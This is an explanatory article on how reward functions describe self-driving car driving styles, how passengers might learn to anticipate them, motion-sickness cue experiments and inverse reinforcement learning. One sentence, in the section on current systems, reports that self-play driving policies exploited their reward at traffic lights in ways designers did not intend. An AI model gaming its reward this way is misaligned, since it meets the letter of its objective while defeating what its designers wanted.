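# Driving styles, reward functions and how passengers learn to anticipate a self-driving car

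## What is a driving style, and how can a reward function describe it?

A self-driving car trades safety, speed and comfort against one another throughout a trip. Engineers can write those trade-offs as a reward function, a rule that scores each possible drive, and the car picks the drive with the highest score. Passengers see only the resulting driving, but with time they can learn what to expect.

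*Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) describes a passenger whose car has to change lanes quickly to make a right turn. The car could speed up and merge in front of another car, but it brakes suddenly and merges behind it. A passenger who knows that the car is defensive, and so readily gives up time to stay clear of other traffic, would expect the braking, but someone new to the car would not and might be frightened by it.

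The experienced passenger knows the car's driving style. The term comes from traffic psychology. In *Trade-off between jerk and time headway as an indicator of driving style*, Itkonen, Pekkanen and colleagues (2017) define it as a habitual way of driving that is characteristic of a driver or a group of drivers, a definition they take from Fridulv Sagberg and co-authors. Style differs from skill, which is how well someone drives, and it covers only routine behaviour, so a panic reaction in an emergency does not count.

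Engineers need a definition of driving style that they can compute and that applies to a car, which has no habits in the psychologist's sense. *Inverse Learning for Data-driven Calibration of Model-based Statistical Path Planning* (Menner, Berntorp and colleagues, 2020) defines a driving style as a person's preferences among objectives that can conflict, such as time to the destination, comfort and cautiousness. A car's driving style is then a consistent way of trading off safety, speed and comfort.

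Such trade-offs appear even in very simple driving. Itkonen and colleagues had 15 people follow a car that kept changing speed in a simulator, with the steering disabled so that they used only the pedals. Some drivers stayed close and drove jerkily, while others hung back and drove smoothly. A driver who stays close has less room to absorb the lead car's changes of speed, so it is hard to keep a short gap and still drive smoothly.

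### Writing the trade-off as a score

Three more terms are needed to turn a style into a score. A trajectory is the path and speed of a car over a stretch of time. A feature is a measurable property of a trajectory, such as how close the car comes to other cars or how hard it brakes. A weight is a number that says how much a feature counts. The usual reward function multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results:

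R(ξ) = θ · φ(ξ) = θ₁φ₁(ξ) + θ₂φ₂(ξ) + … + θₙφₙ(ξ)

Here ξ (the Greek letter xi) is a trajectory and R(ξ) is its score. φ(ξ) is the list of the trajectory's n feature values, θ is the list of weights, one for each feature, and the dot means multiplying each feature value by its weight and adding the results. Features that the car should avoid get negative weights. Some papers instead use a cost function, which is the reward function with its sign reversed, so the car looks for the trajectory with the lowest value.

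The feature values depend on the scene, which consists of the lanes, the other cars, and the car's starting point and destination. The weights stay the same from one scene to the next, so the weights describe the style.

A small example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose the car from the opening scene has two trajectories to choose from, and that only two features matter. Closeness runs from 0, for a car far from all others, up towards 1, and delay counts the seconds lost. The reward function is

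reward = −c × closeness − delay

where c is the weight on closeness. In the notation above, θ is the pair (−c, −1).

| Trajectory | Closeness | Delay | Score with c = 10 | Score with c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge ahead | 0.6 | 1 | −7 | −3.4 |
| Merge behind | 0.1 | 4 | −5 | −4.4 |

With c = 10 the better score is −5, so the car brakes and merges behind. With c = 4 the better score is −3.4, so the car speeds up and merges ahead. Merging behind takes 3 seconds longer but reduces closeness by 0.5, so it scores higher when 0.5 × c is more than 3, which means c is above 6. At c = 6, both trajectories score −4.6. The car will accept up to c extra seconds to reduce closeness by one unit.

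Now suppose that traffic is heavier and merging behind costs 8 seconds instead of 4. The car with c = 10 scores −7 for merging ahead and −9 for merging behind, and it merges ahead. Nothing about its style has changed. A passenger who had learned only that "this car merges behind" would be wrong here, while one with a feel for how much time the car will give up for space has a fair chance of being right. (The flip has moved to c = 14.)

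The weight c makes no difference when the lane is empty. Closeness is then zero for every trajectory, so the car takes the quickest route into the lane whether c is 4 or 400. A passenger who watches learns nothing about how the car would treat another driver. Huang and colleagues make the same point about a car alone on a highway, which keeps to its lane at the speed limit whatever its trade-off between efficiency and distance.

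### Reward functions in research and in current systems

In their experiments, Huang and colleagues taught people a reward function with five features: closeness to the other car, acceleration, deviation from the starting speed, turning, and distance from the goal. The weights are −64, −0.1, −1, −0.1 and −0.5, respectively. They describe this car as not overly cautious about staying away from others, despite the large weight on closeness. That weight is probably large because of scale: they rescaled the other four features to run from 0 to 1 but left closeness in its own units, so the weights can't be compared without considering the features they multiply.

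Huang and colleagues argue that the linear form does not limit what the reward function can describe, because a feature can be as complicated as the designer likes. That is true, but the difficulty is then in choosing the features, and a feature that the designer leaves out cannot influence the score.

Weighted rewards of this kind are still used, for example in self-play training, where simulated cars learn to drive among copies of themselves. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, train a driving policy (the program that maps what the car observes to what it does) on a weighted sum of terms such as collisions, leaving the road and comfort. They draw new weights for each simulated car at the start of every episode and give them to the policy as an input. One policy can therefore drive cautiously or aggressively, depending on the weights it receives.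 *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) uses a similar method with ten adjustable numbers, and holds them fixed at test time to get a particular kind of driver.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained policies on the map of a real city and confirmed that varying the reward weights produced the intended range of driving styles. But the reward gave the policies no incentive to stop at stop signs, and at traffic lights they exploited it in ways the designers had not intended. *CounterPlay* (2026) searches for better responses to situations in which a self-play policy has failed. Searching with only a cautious reward profile led to fewer at-fault collisions and road departures than searching with only an aggressive one, but the cars also completed fewer of their drives.

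A self-driving car trained to imitate logs of human driving may contain no explicit reward function. Imitation is the dominant way to train end-to-end models, which go straight from sensor inputs to a planned path, and Rowe and colleagues describe a decisive shift in the field towards such models. Even in their system, the weighted reward trains a teacher policy, and the model that drives from images learns from the teacher's trajectories. In such cases a reward function only describes the car's behaviour from the outside, and it helps a passenger anticipate the car only to the extent that the car drives as if it were following that function.

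### Two directions of learning

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts with behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which looks for behaviour that scores well on a given reward function.

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a robot that must cross a city quickly and has only an expert's example routes to learn from. A robot that copies the expert's turns may fail at an intersection the expert never visited. With IRL, the robot could infer that the expert prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, and apply that preference to streets outside the examples. An inherent weakness of IRL is that several reward functions can usually explain the same drives.

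In most work on driving style, a person gives demonstrations, which are example drives, and the car learns weights that reproduce the person's style. In Huang and colleagues' work, the car already has its reward function, and the passenger infers it by watching the car drive.

In the merging example, a passenger could in principle narrow the weight c to a range after two short drives. If the car merges behind in the first scene, c must be above 6. If the same car later merges ahead when waiting would delay it by 8 seconds, c must be below 14. It matters which drives the passenger happens to see, because any number of lane changes into an empty lane would not have narrowed the range at all.

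A car that learns from people succeeds if it ends up driving in the style they showed it or wanted from it, while a passenger learning about a car succeeds if they can say what it will do in a situation they have not yet seen. A car can therefore be easy to predict even if it has learned a style that nobody likes. The passenger also has less precise information, since a computer can compare recorded trajectories exactly, but a person in the back seat has only an impression of the size of a gap and the feeling of being pushed forward when the car brakes. Huang and colleagues assume that passengers already know which features matter. This is a generous assumption, because a real passenger may not know whether the car braked for the vehicle alongside, for the turn, or for something further down the road.

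Huang and colleagues say that people need only an implicit, qualitative understanding of the trade-offs that the car makes. The arithmetic supports this, at least in simple scenes. In the first merging scene, a passenger who believes that c is 7 and one who believes that it is 50 both predict correctly what a car with c = 10 will do. A passenger predicts wrongly only when the flip point falls between their estimate of c and the true value, as it does in heavier traffic for the passenger who guesses 50. So passengers need a more precise estimate only when the car's decision is a close call.

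### The axis from defensive to aggressive

The most common way to summarize a driving style is to place it on a line from defensive to aggressive. To place drivers on that line, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, had 15 people drive a simulator and measured ten features of their driving across four tasks. Several features concern headway, the gap to the car in front, measured both as a distance and as a time (the distance divided by the driver's own speed). Others are the distance from an intersection at which the driver starts to brake, the speed at the intersection, and the highest speed during a turn. Longer gaps, earlier braking and slower turns count as more defensive. Basu and colleagues put the features on a common scale, averaged them within each task, and then averaged the tasks to get one defensiveness score per person.

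As a check, they scored two reference cars, one made to drive defensively and one aggressively. The aggressive car scored lower, as expected, and about 87% of the participants fell between the two. But the average score hid a reversal in one of the individual features. When the cars moved back into the right lane after overtaking, the aggressive car left more room for the car behind it than the defensive one did.

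Other researchers simplify style in a similar way. *TGLD* (2025), a model for lane changes among human drivers, has separate weights for safety, comfort and efficiency, and adds a single style factor, set to 0.7 for aggressive drivers, 0.5 for normal ones and 0.3 for defensive ones. *STAGE* (2026) gives the user one adjustable value, and higher settings make the car drive faster and overtake more. *StyleDrive* (2025) sorts recorded drives into aggressive, normal and conservative, but uses different measurements for different traffic scenes. Where a side road meets a main road, for example, it uses average speed and how strongly and steadily the car accelerates. Varying the measurements seems sensible, because the same behaviour can mean different things in different scenes.

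Psychologists have long used more than one dimension to describe driving style. *Interconnection between Driving Style, Traffic Locus of Control, and Impulsivity* sets out eight styles in four groups: reckless and careless, anxious, angry and hostile, and patient and careful. Some drivers in *DISC* (2025), a dataset of driving in simulated crashes, combined "angry" and "careful" as their two strongest styles, a mix with no obvious place on a single line. But researchers haven't settled on an alternative to the line. In *A Review of Research on Driving Styles and Road Safety*, Sagberg and Selpi found studies of a wide variety of styles and an acute need for a framework to unify them.

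The best evidence for cars comes from *MAVERIC* (Schrum, Sumner and colleagues, 2023), in which a neural network was trained to describe each driver's style with three numbers. The researchers could make a simulated car more aggressive or more cautious by adjusting these numbers along one axis, while its minimum headway and share of time in the left lane held steady. Basu and colleagues count headway as part of defensiveness, so a car can apparently become more aggressive in one respect without changing in another. The simulation used light traffic on a two-lane highway, and these properties might be more closely linked on busier roads.

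The word "defensive" helps a passenger predict whether the car will favor space or time when the two conflict, as in the merge. But it is little help in predicting how fast the same car will take a corner on an empty street, because that depends on other weights in the reward function.

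## What do passengers gain from predicting the car?

A passenger who expects a defensive car to brake should be less alarmed when it does, and might also feel less sick and have better grounds for trusting the car. Of these benefits, researchers have tested reduced motion sickness the most, but nearly always by announcing the car's next movement rather than teaching passengers how it drives.

### Why passengers get sick more than drivers

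The usual explanation for motion sickness is the neural mismatch theory, which holds that people become sick when the motion they sense keeps differing from the motion they expect. In this theory, the brain uses an internal model of the body's motion to predict what the eyes, inner ear and sense of touch will register next. When people move deliberately, the brain sends a command to the muscles and a copy of it (the efference copy) to the internal model, which uses the copy to predict the resulting sensations. When a vehicle moves them, there is no command to copy, so the prediction is poorer.

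*Knowing what's coming*, by Kuiper, Bos and colleagues, explains why the brain would need such a model. Nerve signals arrive late, the senses are imperfect, and the forces felt during acceleration are hard to tell apart from gravity.

A driver who presses the brake pedal can use that command to predict the jolt, but a passenger has no such command. Kuiper and colleagues cite an experiment in which Rolnick and Lubow exposed pairs of people to identical motion and gave only one person in each pair control over it. The person in control became less sick. But someone who controls the motion also knows what is coming, so the experiment can't show whether control or prediction helped.

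Self-driving cars turn drivers into passengers, and many of those passengers will want to read or watch a screen. *Vestibular time constant and individual susceptibility to motion sickness in real-world driving* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that fully automated vehicles would regularly make 6–10% of their adult American passengers feel at least somewhat sick.

### Predictable motion on a sled

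In an earlier experiment, Kuiper and colleagues tested anticipation in people who had no control at all. They put 17 participants in a closed cabin on a 40-metre rail, with no view out and no airflow to give the motion away. The cabin repeatedly moved 9 metres and came back, which took 8 seconds each time. Each participant sat through three 15-minute sessions on separate days:

- In the predictable session, the cabin always moved forward first, and every pause lasted 8 seconds.
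- In another session, the pauses were just as regular, but the cabin sometimes moved backward first.
- In the remaining session, the cabin always moved forward first, but the pauses varied between 4 and 12 seconds.

Participants rated their symptoms every minute on a scale from 0 (no problems) to 10 (vomiting), with nausea starting at 6. After 15 minutes, the average was 2.36 in the predictable session and 3.58 in each of the other two, about 52% higher. The sessions contained the same number of movements of the same strength, so the difference most likely came from how well participants could predict the movements.

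Varying the direction alone made people sicker, even though regular pauses let them anticipate when the cabin would move. Apparently they needed to know both when it would move and which way.

### Announcing the next movement

Real traffic is never as regular as the predictable session, but a self-driving car usually plans its movements seconds ahead and could announce them. Kuiper and colleagues tested such announcements on the same sled with 20 people, varying both the timing and the direction of the movements. In one session, a recorded voice said "forward" or "backward" one second before each movement. In the control session, the voice said one of the two words at random, after the movement had begun.

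After 15 minutes, the average sickness rating was 3.45 with useful announcements, 17% lower than the 4.15 with useless ones. The difference over the whole session was statistically significant (p = .025), with a partial eta squared of 0.238. Roughly speaking, the announcements accounted for 24% of the variation in ratings that remained after setting aside each person's general proneness to sickness.

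In *The (in)effectiveness of anticipatory vibrotactile cues in mitigating motion sickness*, Reuten, Smeets and colleagues (2023) tested seat vibrations instead of spoken cues, which passengers might miss or find annoying while talking or listening to music. Their 20 participants felt a short buzz 0.33, 1 or 3 seconds before each movement, depending on the session. The buzzes didn't measurably reduce sickness at any of these lead times.

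To compare experiments, Reuten and colleagues use a measure of relative reduction:

R = (C − A) / (C + A)

Here C is the sum of the sickness ratings in the control session and A is the sum in the session with useful cues. R is 0 if the cues make no difference, 1 if they remove all symptoms, and negative if they make people sicker. The ratings fall by a fraction 2R / (1 + R), so an R of 0.10 is a reduction of about 18%.

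Two more experiments use the same measure. *Mitigating Motion Sickness by Anticipatory Cues* (Reuten, Bos and colleagues, 2024) compared voice and vibration cues on the sled with 24 people. *Anticipatory cues can mitigate car sickness on the road* (Reuten, Yunus and colleagues, 2024) tested 14 Volvo employees in the back seat of a real car on a closed test track.

| Experiment | Cue | What varied | R | Fall in ratings | Significant? |
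|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sled, 20 people (Kuiper and colleagues) | Voice | Timing and direction | 0.10 | 18% | Yes |
| Sled, 20 people (Reuten and colleagues) | Vibration | Timing | 0.03 | 6% | No |
| Sled, 24 people (Reuten and colleagues) | Voice | Timing and direction | 0.08 | 15% | No |
| Same sled experiment | Vibration | Timing and direction | 0.09 | 17% | No |
| Test track, 14 people (Reuten and colleagues) | Voice | Timing and type of manoeuvre | 0.10 | 18% | No |
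| Same track experiment | Vibration | Timing and type of manoeuvre | 0.26 | 41% | Yes |

### Do the cues work?

After the first vibration experiment failed, Reuten and colleagues suggested that the motion had been too easy to predict. The sled always went forward first, so a cue could only signal when it would move. The 24-person experiment was a fair test of that idea because it also varied the direction, which the cues announced. The estimated effect was larger than before but still not significant, although the vibrations came close (p = .059).

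Reuten and colleagues then considered a second explanation, that the experiments were too small to detect a modest effect. They pooled their two sled experiments with the voice experiment by Kuiper and colleagues in an internal meta-analysis, a joint analysis of a group's own comparable studies. It gave an R of 0.06, or about 11% less sickness, and the lower end of the confidence interval was 0.02. The effect on the sled is therefore probably real but small. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and it includes the positive result that prompted the later work. They defend including that result by noting that the voice experiment carries less weight than the other two and that its effect did not differ significantly from theirs.

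Reuten and colleagues conclude that cues probably help everyone slightly, and that the remaining differences between people are noise. Some passengers seemed to benefit far more than others, but the results varied just as much from person to person when the researchers compared two control sessions in which neither set of cues was useful. People who did well with the voice were also not especially likely to do well with the vibrations.

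The 41% on the test track is the most encouraging figure, and it comes from a setting much closer to a real trip. A trained driver followed a script of accelerations, braking and lane changes while opaque screens blocked the passengers' view. About one second before each manoeuvre, the seat vibrated near the knees for acceleration, near the hips for braking, or under the left or right leg for a lane change to that side. Reuten and colleagues think the vibrations worked better on the track than on the sled because the passengers had more to be uncertain about.

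This result calls for caution because the sample was tiny and the control session had no cues, whereas the sled experiments used useless ones. Participants therefore knew when they were getting help and may have expected to feel better. Reuten and colleagues argue that distraction doesn't explain the result, since the voice should have been just as distracting but helped less. But they can't rule out that the buzzes changed how passengers held their heads, which affects motion sickness on its own. The voice did as well on the track as in the experiment by Kuiper and colleagues (an R of 0.10 in both), so its effect may have missed significance only because there were too few participants. Most participants preferred the vibrations, though, and described the voice as intrusive.

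### Knowing the next movement and knowing the style

A car that gives cues does the predicting for its passengers, who can be reading and don't need to know anything about how it drives. But hearing "slow" before one manoeuvre doesn't help them predict the next one. Passengers who know the car's style can work out what it will do several seconds ahead, without a cue and in places they have never been, but they have to watch the road and can't look at a laptop at the same time.

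We can therefore learn little from the cue experiments about the value of knowing a driving style. Passengers could not see the road in any of them, so even a passenger who understood the style perfectly could not have used that knowledge.

Knowing the car's style lets a passenger predict that it will brake, but not exactly when. On the sled, irregular timing alone made people as sick as irregular direction did. In the first vibration experiment, participants liked the 3-second warning least, and several told Reuten and colleagues that it was too long to judge when the sled would move. Sickness ratings did not differ between the lead times, so this is evidence only about what participants found useful. A general expectation of braking may therefore reduce alarm more than nausea. A passenger who can see the road could better predict the timing by watching the gap close.

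To benefit from a car's regularities, passengers also have to notice them. In *On the road to comfort* (2024), researchers at Delft University of Technology gave 20 students two half-hour drives in a moving simulator. Each drive had 60 curves, and the students couldn't see the road. In one drive, three right turns always followed three left turns, while in the other the order was close to random. The braking, turning and accelerating were otherwise identical.

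None of the participants could describe the repeating pattern, though the researchers had expected them to recognize it. The final sickness ratings were 1.95 for the repeating drive and 2.25 for the irregular one, a difference that could easily be chance (p = .336). Participants' heads also lagged behind the turns by about the same amount of time in both drives, which suggests that they were not unconsciously anticipating the turns. Still, 14 of the 20 found the repeating drive more comfortable.

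The experiment shows that people can sit through a simple pattern of turns for half an hour without learning it, at least when other motion surrounds it and they can't see out. That pattern is part of the route rather than a driving style. A style should be harder to detect, because it only shows in how the car responds to a particular scene.

None of these experiments compared passengers who had learned a car's style with passengers who had not. A direct test would give both groups the same ride, with a view of the road, and measure whether those who knew the style felt less sick or less alarmed. Until someone does this, the benefit of knowing a car's style can only be inferred from the benefit of knowing its next movement.

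### Alarm and comfort

Experiments on comfort have more often varied the driving style itself. In *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving*, van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues (2025) had 32 participants ride in a moving simulator as the car took a right-hand corner and then braked for a stop sign. Each person rode in both a calm and a more dynamic style, and a pedestrian sometimes crossed at the sign. Participants turned a knob throughout to show how comfortable they felt.

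Comfort fell during cornering and braking, and it fell further in the dynamic style. The pedestrian made no significant difference in the calm style, but in the dynamic style the drop was twice as large when someone was crossing. The car moved the same way with and without the pedestrian, apart from the time it stood waiting. Part of the passengers' discomfort must therefore have come from the thought of what would happen if the car failed to stop.

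Van Elburg and colleagues had each participant experience every condition twice and filmed their faces. Of the 24 people whose faces they could analyse in the most critical condition, only nine showed any reaction, and just one of these reacted as strongly the second time. The comfort ratings, however, stayed fairly consistent, so the surprise seems to have worn off while the discomfort remained. The faces are weak evidence, since eight of the nine showed a happy expression and only four showed surprise. But the ratings alone raise doubt about how much familiarity helps. A passenger who knows that the car brakes late may expect the discomfort and still feel it.

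The participants recognized the styles quickly. After one drive in each style, with no pedestrian, all but one could say which was calm and which was dynamic. Later, when the drives came in random order, everyone identified the styles correctly with the pedestrian present, but seven of the 32 made a mistake without one. This suggests that passengers learn something about a style from very little driving, although telling two styles apart is much easier than predicting what either would do at an unfamiliar junction.

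### Trust with good reason

Trust is well founded when it matches what the car can do. Some of van Elburg and colleagues' participants said their trust grew when the calm car braked in good time for the pedestrian, and comfort ratings generally rose once the car had stopped. These passengers had some evidence for trusting the car more, though only from one situation.

However, passengers who can predict a car better may not trust it more. A passenger who learns that a car accepts small gaps might trust it less in heavy traffic, and could be right to. Passengers also can't learn from a few comfortable rides how often a car crashes. They need crash statistics for that. For example, Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* cites a report by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which found that Waymo's robotaxis were involved in roughly 65% fewer crashes than human drivers in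 2025. Knowing a car's style helps passengers predict what it will do when nothing goes wrong.

### Sudden stops

Unexpected movements can injure people in a car as well as frighten them. In 2026 the news site TechCrunch reviewed injury records from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration and found that test drivers for the robotaxi companies Waymo and Zoox had suffered whiplash and sprains. SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* counts at least 24 injuries from sudden braking and swerving in TechCrunch's data for 2024 and 2025. According to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*, Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries in 2025, mostly from aggressive braking. One driver in Phoenix was off work for more than 150 days.

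The people in these records were employees testing the cars, who spend far more time in them than a customer does. TechCrunch acknowledged that the records are incomplete. They also don't show how much of the harm came from surprise and how much from the force of the braking. A stop hard enough to cause whiplash might injure even someone who saw it coming, though a person who expects a stop can at least brace for it.

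Knowing the car's style probably wouldn't have helped in many of these cases. Engadget reports that the cars often braked for debris that wasn't there, and that Zoox's software sometimes shut down and stopped the car suddenly. A passenger predicts what the car will do by applying its priorities to the scene they both face. If the car wrongly detects an obstacle on an empty road, it may be following its reward function exactly when it brakes, but the passenger sees no reason to expect braking. A software shutdown has nothing to do with the reward function.

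Cues would also work poorly here. Reuten and colleagues recommend them partly because automated vehicles can predict their own motion very well, which is true of a planned lane change. But a car that has only just detected an obstacle, real or not, doesn't have a second to warn its passengers.

### Can prediction do harm?

Advance information can make a ride feel worse. Before the last four drives, van Elburg and colleagues falsely told participants that the car might now hit a pedestrian, to keep them engaged. One participant afterwards described a drive as more aggressive than before and was surprised to hear that it had been identical. This is a single remark, but it fits the finding that discomfort depends on what passengers think could happen. A passenger who has learned that a car is aggressive might feel uneasy before every junction, even those where it does nothing unusual.

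Frequent announcements carry a similar risk, because they draw attention to movements that a passenger might have ignored. Reuten and colleagues advise against cues for motion that is unlikely to make anyone sick, since passengers may get annoyed and switch the system off.

The opposite danger is complacency. Someone who has watched a car handle a hundred merges well may stop paying attention. This is usually harmless in a robotaxi, but not in a car that can ask its occupant to take over. None of the experiments above measured complacency. A passenger learns the car's style from drives in which its sensors and software worked, so knowing that style doesn't help the passenger predict when they will fail.

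Robotaxi passengers have to decide what to do if something seems wrong. Engadget lists sudden braking and unpredictable swerving among the signs of a malfunction, and notes that Waymo's and Tesla's robotaxis let riders tell the car to pull over. A rider who knows how the car normally drives can more easily spot an unusual stop. But the same rider might also attribute a third hard stop on an empty road to a cautious driving style and stay in the car.

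## How does a car learn a driving style from demonstrations?

Engineers traditionally choose the weights in a car's reward function by hand. They try some numbers, see how the car drives, and adjust them. Rosbach (2024), in *A Hybrid Approach to Automated Driving*, calls this tuning tedious. His thesis, which draws on work at Volkswagen, automates it with inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers the weights from recordings of people driving.

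The standard form of IRL for driving is feature-based. It searches for reward weights that make the car's average on each feature match the person's. If the driver usually brakes gently and leaves long gaps, the car should too.

### The learning loop

1. A person drives, and the car records the trajectories.
2. A program computes the features of each recorded trajectory and averages them.
3. The program starts with a guess at the weights, often zero for all of them.
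4. From the same starting positions as in the recordings, it generates the drives that the current weights favour.
5. It averages the features of the generated drives and compares them with the person's averages.
6. It adjusts the weights to shrink the differences. If the generated drives come closer to other cars than the person did, for example, the weight on closeness becomes more negative.
7. It repeats steps 4 to 6 until the averages match or stop getting closer.

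*Learning Driving Styles for Autonomous Vehicles from Demonstration* (Kuderer, Gulati and Burgard, 2015) describes an early application of this procedure to individual driving styles. Some people like a sporty ride with strong acceleration and others a relaxed one. Instead of setting dozens of parameters, owners would drive the car in the style they wanted for a while. The method learned weights for features including acceleration, jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes), speed and the distance to other vehicles, and these weights formed a cost function. From recordings of real drivers, it learned cost functions that reproduced their different styles. This tested only whether the method could imitate drivers, and later studies found that people's own driving is a poor guide to how they want to be driven.

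### The maximum-entropy model

Step 4 needs a rule for which drives a set of weights favours. The simplest rule is that the driver always takes the trajectory with the highest score, but people don't behave so consistently. A driver who usually merges behind will sometimes merge ahead in much the same traffic. Most work on driving therefore uses the maximum-entropy model, in which better trajectories are more likely but none is certain:

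P(ξ) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z

R(ξ) is the score of trajectory ξ, as before. Z is the sum of exp(R) over every trajectory the driver could have taken from the same starting point, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. A trajectory that scores one point more than another is about 2.7 times as likely. The name comes from the distribution's entropy, which is the highest of any distribution that matches the driver's average features, so using it means assuming as little as possible beyond those averages.

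The best weights are those that make the recorded drives most probable. For a single recorded trajectory, the logarithm of its probability is

log P(ξ) = θ · φ(ξ) − log Z

To see how this changes with the weights, take the derivative. The first term gives the recorded feature values φ(ξ). The second gives the feature values that the model expects, which are the averages over all possible trajectories, each counted by its probability. The gradient, averaged over the recordings, is therefore

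gradient = demonstrated feature values − expected feature values

and each pass through the loop adds a small multiple of it to the weights. The gradient is zero when the two averages match, so matching features and maximizing the probability of the recordings come to the same thing.

In the merging scene from the first section, merging ahead has a closeness of 0.6 and a delay of 1 second, and merging behind has a closeness of 0.1 and a delay of 4 seconds. Suppose a driver faces this scene ten times and merges behind nine times. The demonstrated closeness is then the average, 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.15. The weight on delay stays at −1, and learning starts with c = 4, so the initial weight on closeness is −4.

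With these weights, merging ahead scores one point more than merging behind, so the model gives it a probability of 73%. The expected closeness is 0.73 × 0.6 + 0.27 × 0.1, or about 0.47. The gradient is 0.15 − 0.47 = −0.32, so a step size of 10 moves the weight on closeness from −4 to about −7.2.

| Pass | c | Probability of merging ahead | Expected closeness | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 73% | 0.47 | −0.32 |
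| 2 | 7.2 | 36% | 0.28 | −0.13 |
| 3 | 8.5 | 23% | 0.21 | −0.06 |
| End | 10.4 | 10% | 0.15 | 0 |

The steps get smaller as the averages approach each other, and c settles at 10.4. If the driver had merged behind all ten times, c would keep growing, because the model always gives merging ahead some probability and a larger c would always fit slightly better. Programmers would then have to stop the search or penalize large weights.

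### Using the model on real roads

The example has only two possible trajectories, but a real car has infinitely many, so nobody can compute Z exactly. Kuderer and colleagues replaced the average over all trajectories with the best trajectory under the current weights. Huang, Lv and Wu (2020), in *Modeling Human Driving Behavior in Highway Scenario using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead use a limited set of candidate trajectories. They assume that a driver considers a few possible manoeuvres and is more likely to pick the better ones.

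The data come from 15 minutes of morning traffic on a 640-metre stretch of US Highway 101. For each recorded trajectory, a program generates alternatives with the same starting point by combining different target speeds with a decision to change lanes or stay. It then simulates each alternative, with the surrounding cars reacting. Without those reactions, a simulated lane change could end in a crash with a car that would have braked in real traffic, and the driver would wrongly appear to have avoided a dangerous manoeuvre. The simulation runs only once, because the alternatives and their features stay the same. Each later pass only recalculates how probable each alternative is under the new weights.

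Huang, Lv and Wu compared a single reward function for all drivers with a separate one for each, and found that the separate functions reproduced human trajectories with 24% less error. People driving on the same road in the same rush hour evidently make different trade-offs, and a small set of weights can capture part of the difference. However, the method assumes that drivers correctly foresee how others will react to them, which is doubtful for a hurried lane change.

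Rosbach also uses the car's own planner to generate many candidate trajectories, and learns the weights with maximum-entropy IRL. In later work, he trained a neural network to choose new weights for each situation, so a driving style is no longer a fixed set of weights. People may well trade time for space differently at a roundabout and on a motorway, and varying the weights lets the car imitate them more closely. But a passenger who has learned the car's trade-off in one place can no longer count on it in another. Changing the weights while driving can also make the car's behaviour inconsistent from one moment to the next, so Rosbach added mechanisms to the network to keep it steady.

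### Many reward functions fit the same drives

The merging example kept the weight on delay fixed. If the program has to learn both weights, the ten recorded merges are not enough. Let d be the size of the weight on delay, so that

reward = −c × closeness − d × delay

Merging behind scores 0.5c − 3d points more than merging ahead. The driver merges behind nine times as often as ahead, and in the maximum-entropy model this requires a difference of 2.2 points (the natural logarithm of 9). Infinitely many pairs of c and d satisfy that condition. They all fit the recordings perfectly, but they disagree once the traffic gets heavier and merging behind costs 8 seconds instead of 4:

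| Weights | Merges behind in the recorded scene | Merges behind in heavier traffic |
|---|---|---|
| c = 4.4, d = 0 | 90% | 90% |
| c = 10.4, d = 1 | 90% | 14% |
| c = 16.4, d = 2 | 90% | 0.3% |

The first row describes someone who doesn't mind delay, and the last describes someone who hates both delay and closeness. Distinguishing between them could take only a few recordings in heavier traffic, but even a thousand more of the same scene would not be enough. Real reward functions are harder to infer because they have more features, which tend to be correlated. A driver who leaves long gaps usually also brakes gently, so the recordings may not show which of the two the driver cares about.

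Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, study what to do when no further data are available. The reward functions that explain the observed behaviour form what they call the feasible set, and existing methods deal with it in three ways:

- Best-case methods take any reward function from the set and hope that it is the right one.
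- Worst-case methods choose the behaviour that would lose the least if the least favourable reward function in the set turned out to be true.
- Average-case methods choose the behaviour that does best on average across the set.

In the heavier traffic of the example, a best-case method might pick the first row and merge behind. If the last row were true, the driver would lose 5.8 points. Merging ahead would lose at most 2.2 points, if the first row were true. A worst-case method that must commit to one manoeuvre would therefore merge ahead, as would a method that averages over the three rows.

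The methods don't always agree, and Lazzati and Metelli favour averaging because worst-case methods can be too conservative. However, they find a flaw in the usual way of averaging, which gives equal weight to every reward function within fixed limits. Some behaviours are optimal under many more reward functions than others, so the average favours them before the program has seen any data. Lazzati and Metelli adjust the limits so that each behaviour starts out equally likely, and derive a formula for the resulting average reward function. They have tested it only in numerical simulations.

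Another approach is to keep track of the uncertainty. Bayesian IRL starts with a probability for every candidate reward function and updates these probabilities with each demonstration, so the result is a distribution instead of one set of weights. A car could use this distribution to drive carefully where the likely candidates would have it act differently, or to ask for a demonstration in the situation that would best tell them apart. In the merging example, it would ask the driver to merge in heavier traffic.

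Until recently, this worked only for small problems. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) makes it faster by first estimating the long-term value of each action and then working back to the reward, which is much easier to compute than the reverse. The researchers tested the method on a highway simulator, among other tasks, and in one case trained it directly on images. They also note that IRL has been used on real vehicles in heavy traffic, but that work on this scale generally learns only one estimate of the reward function. A car that relies on a single estimate can match its demonstrations perfectly and still behave unexpectedly on an unfamiliar road.

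### When calm and aggressive drivers are mixed together

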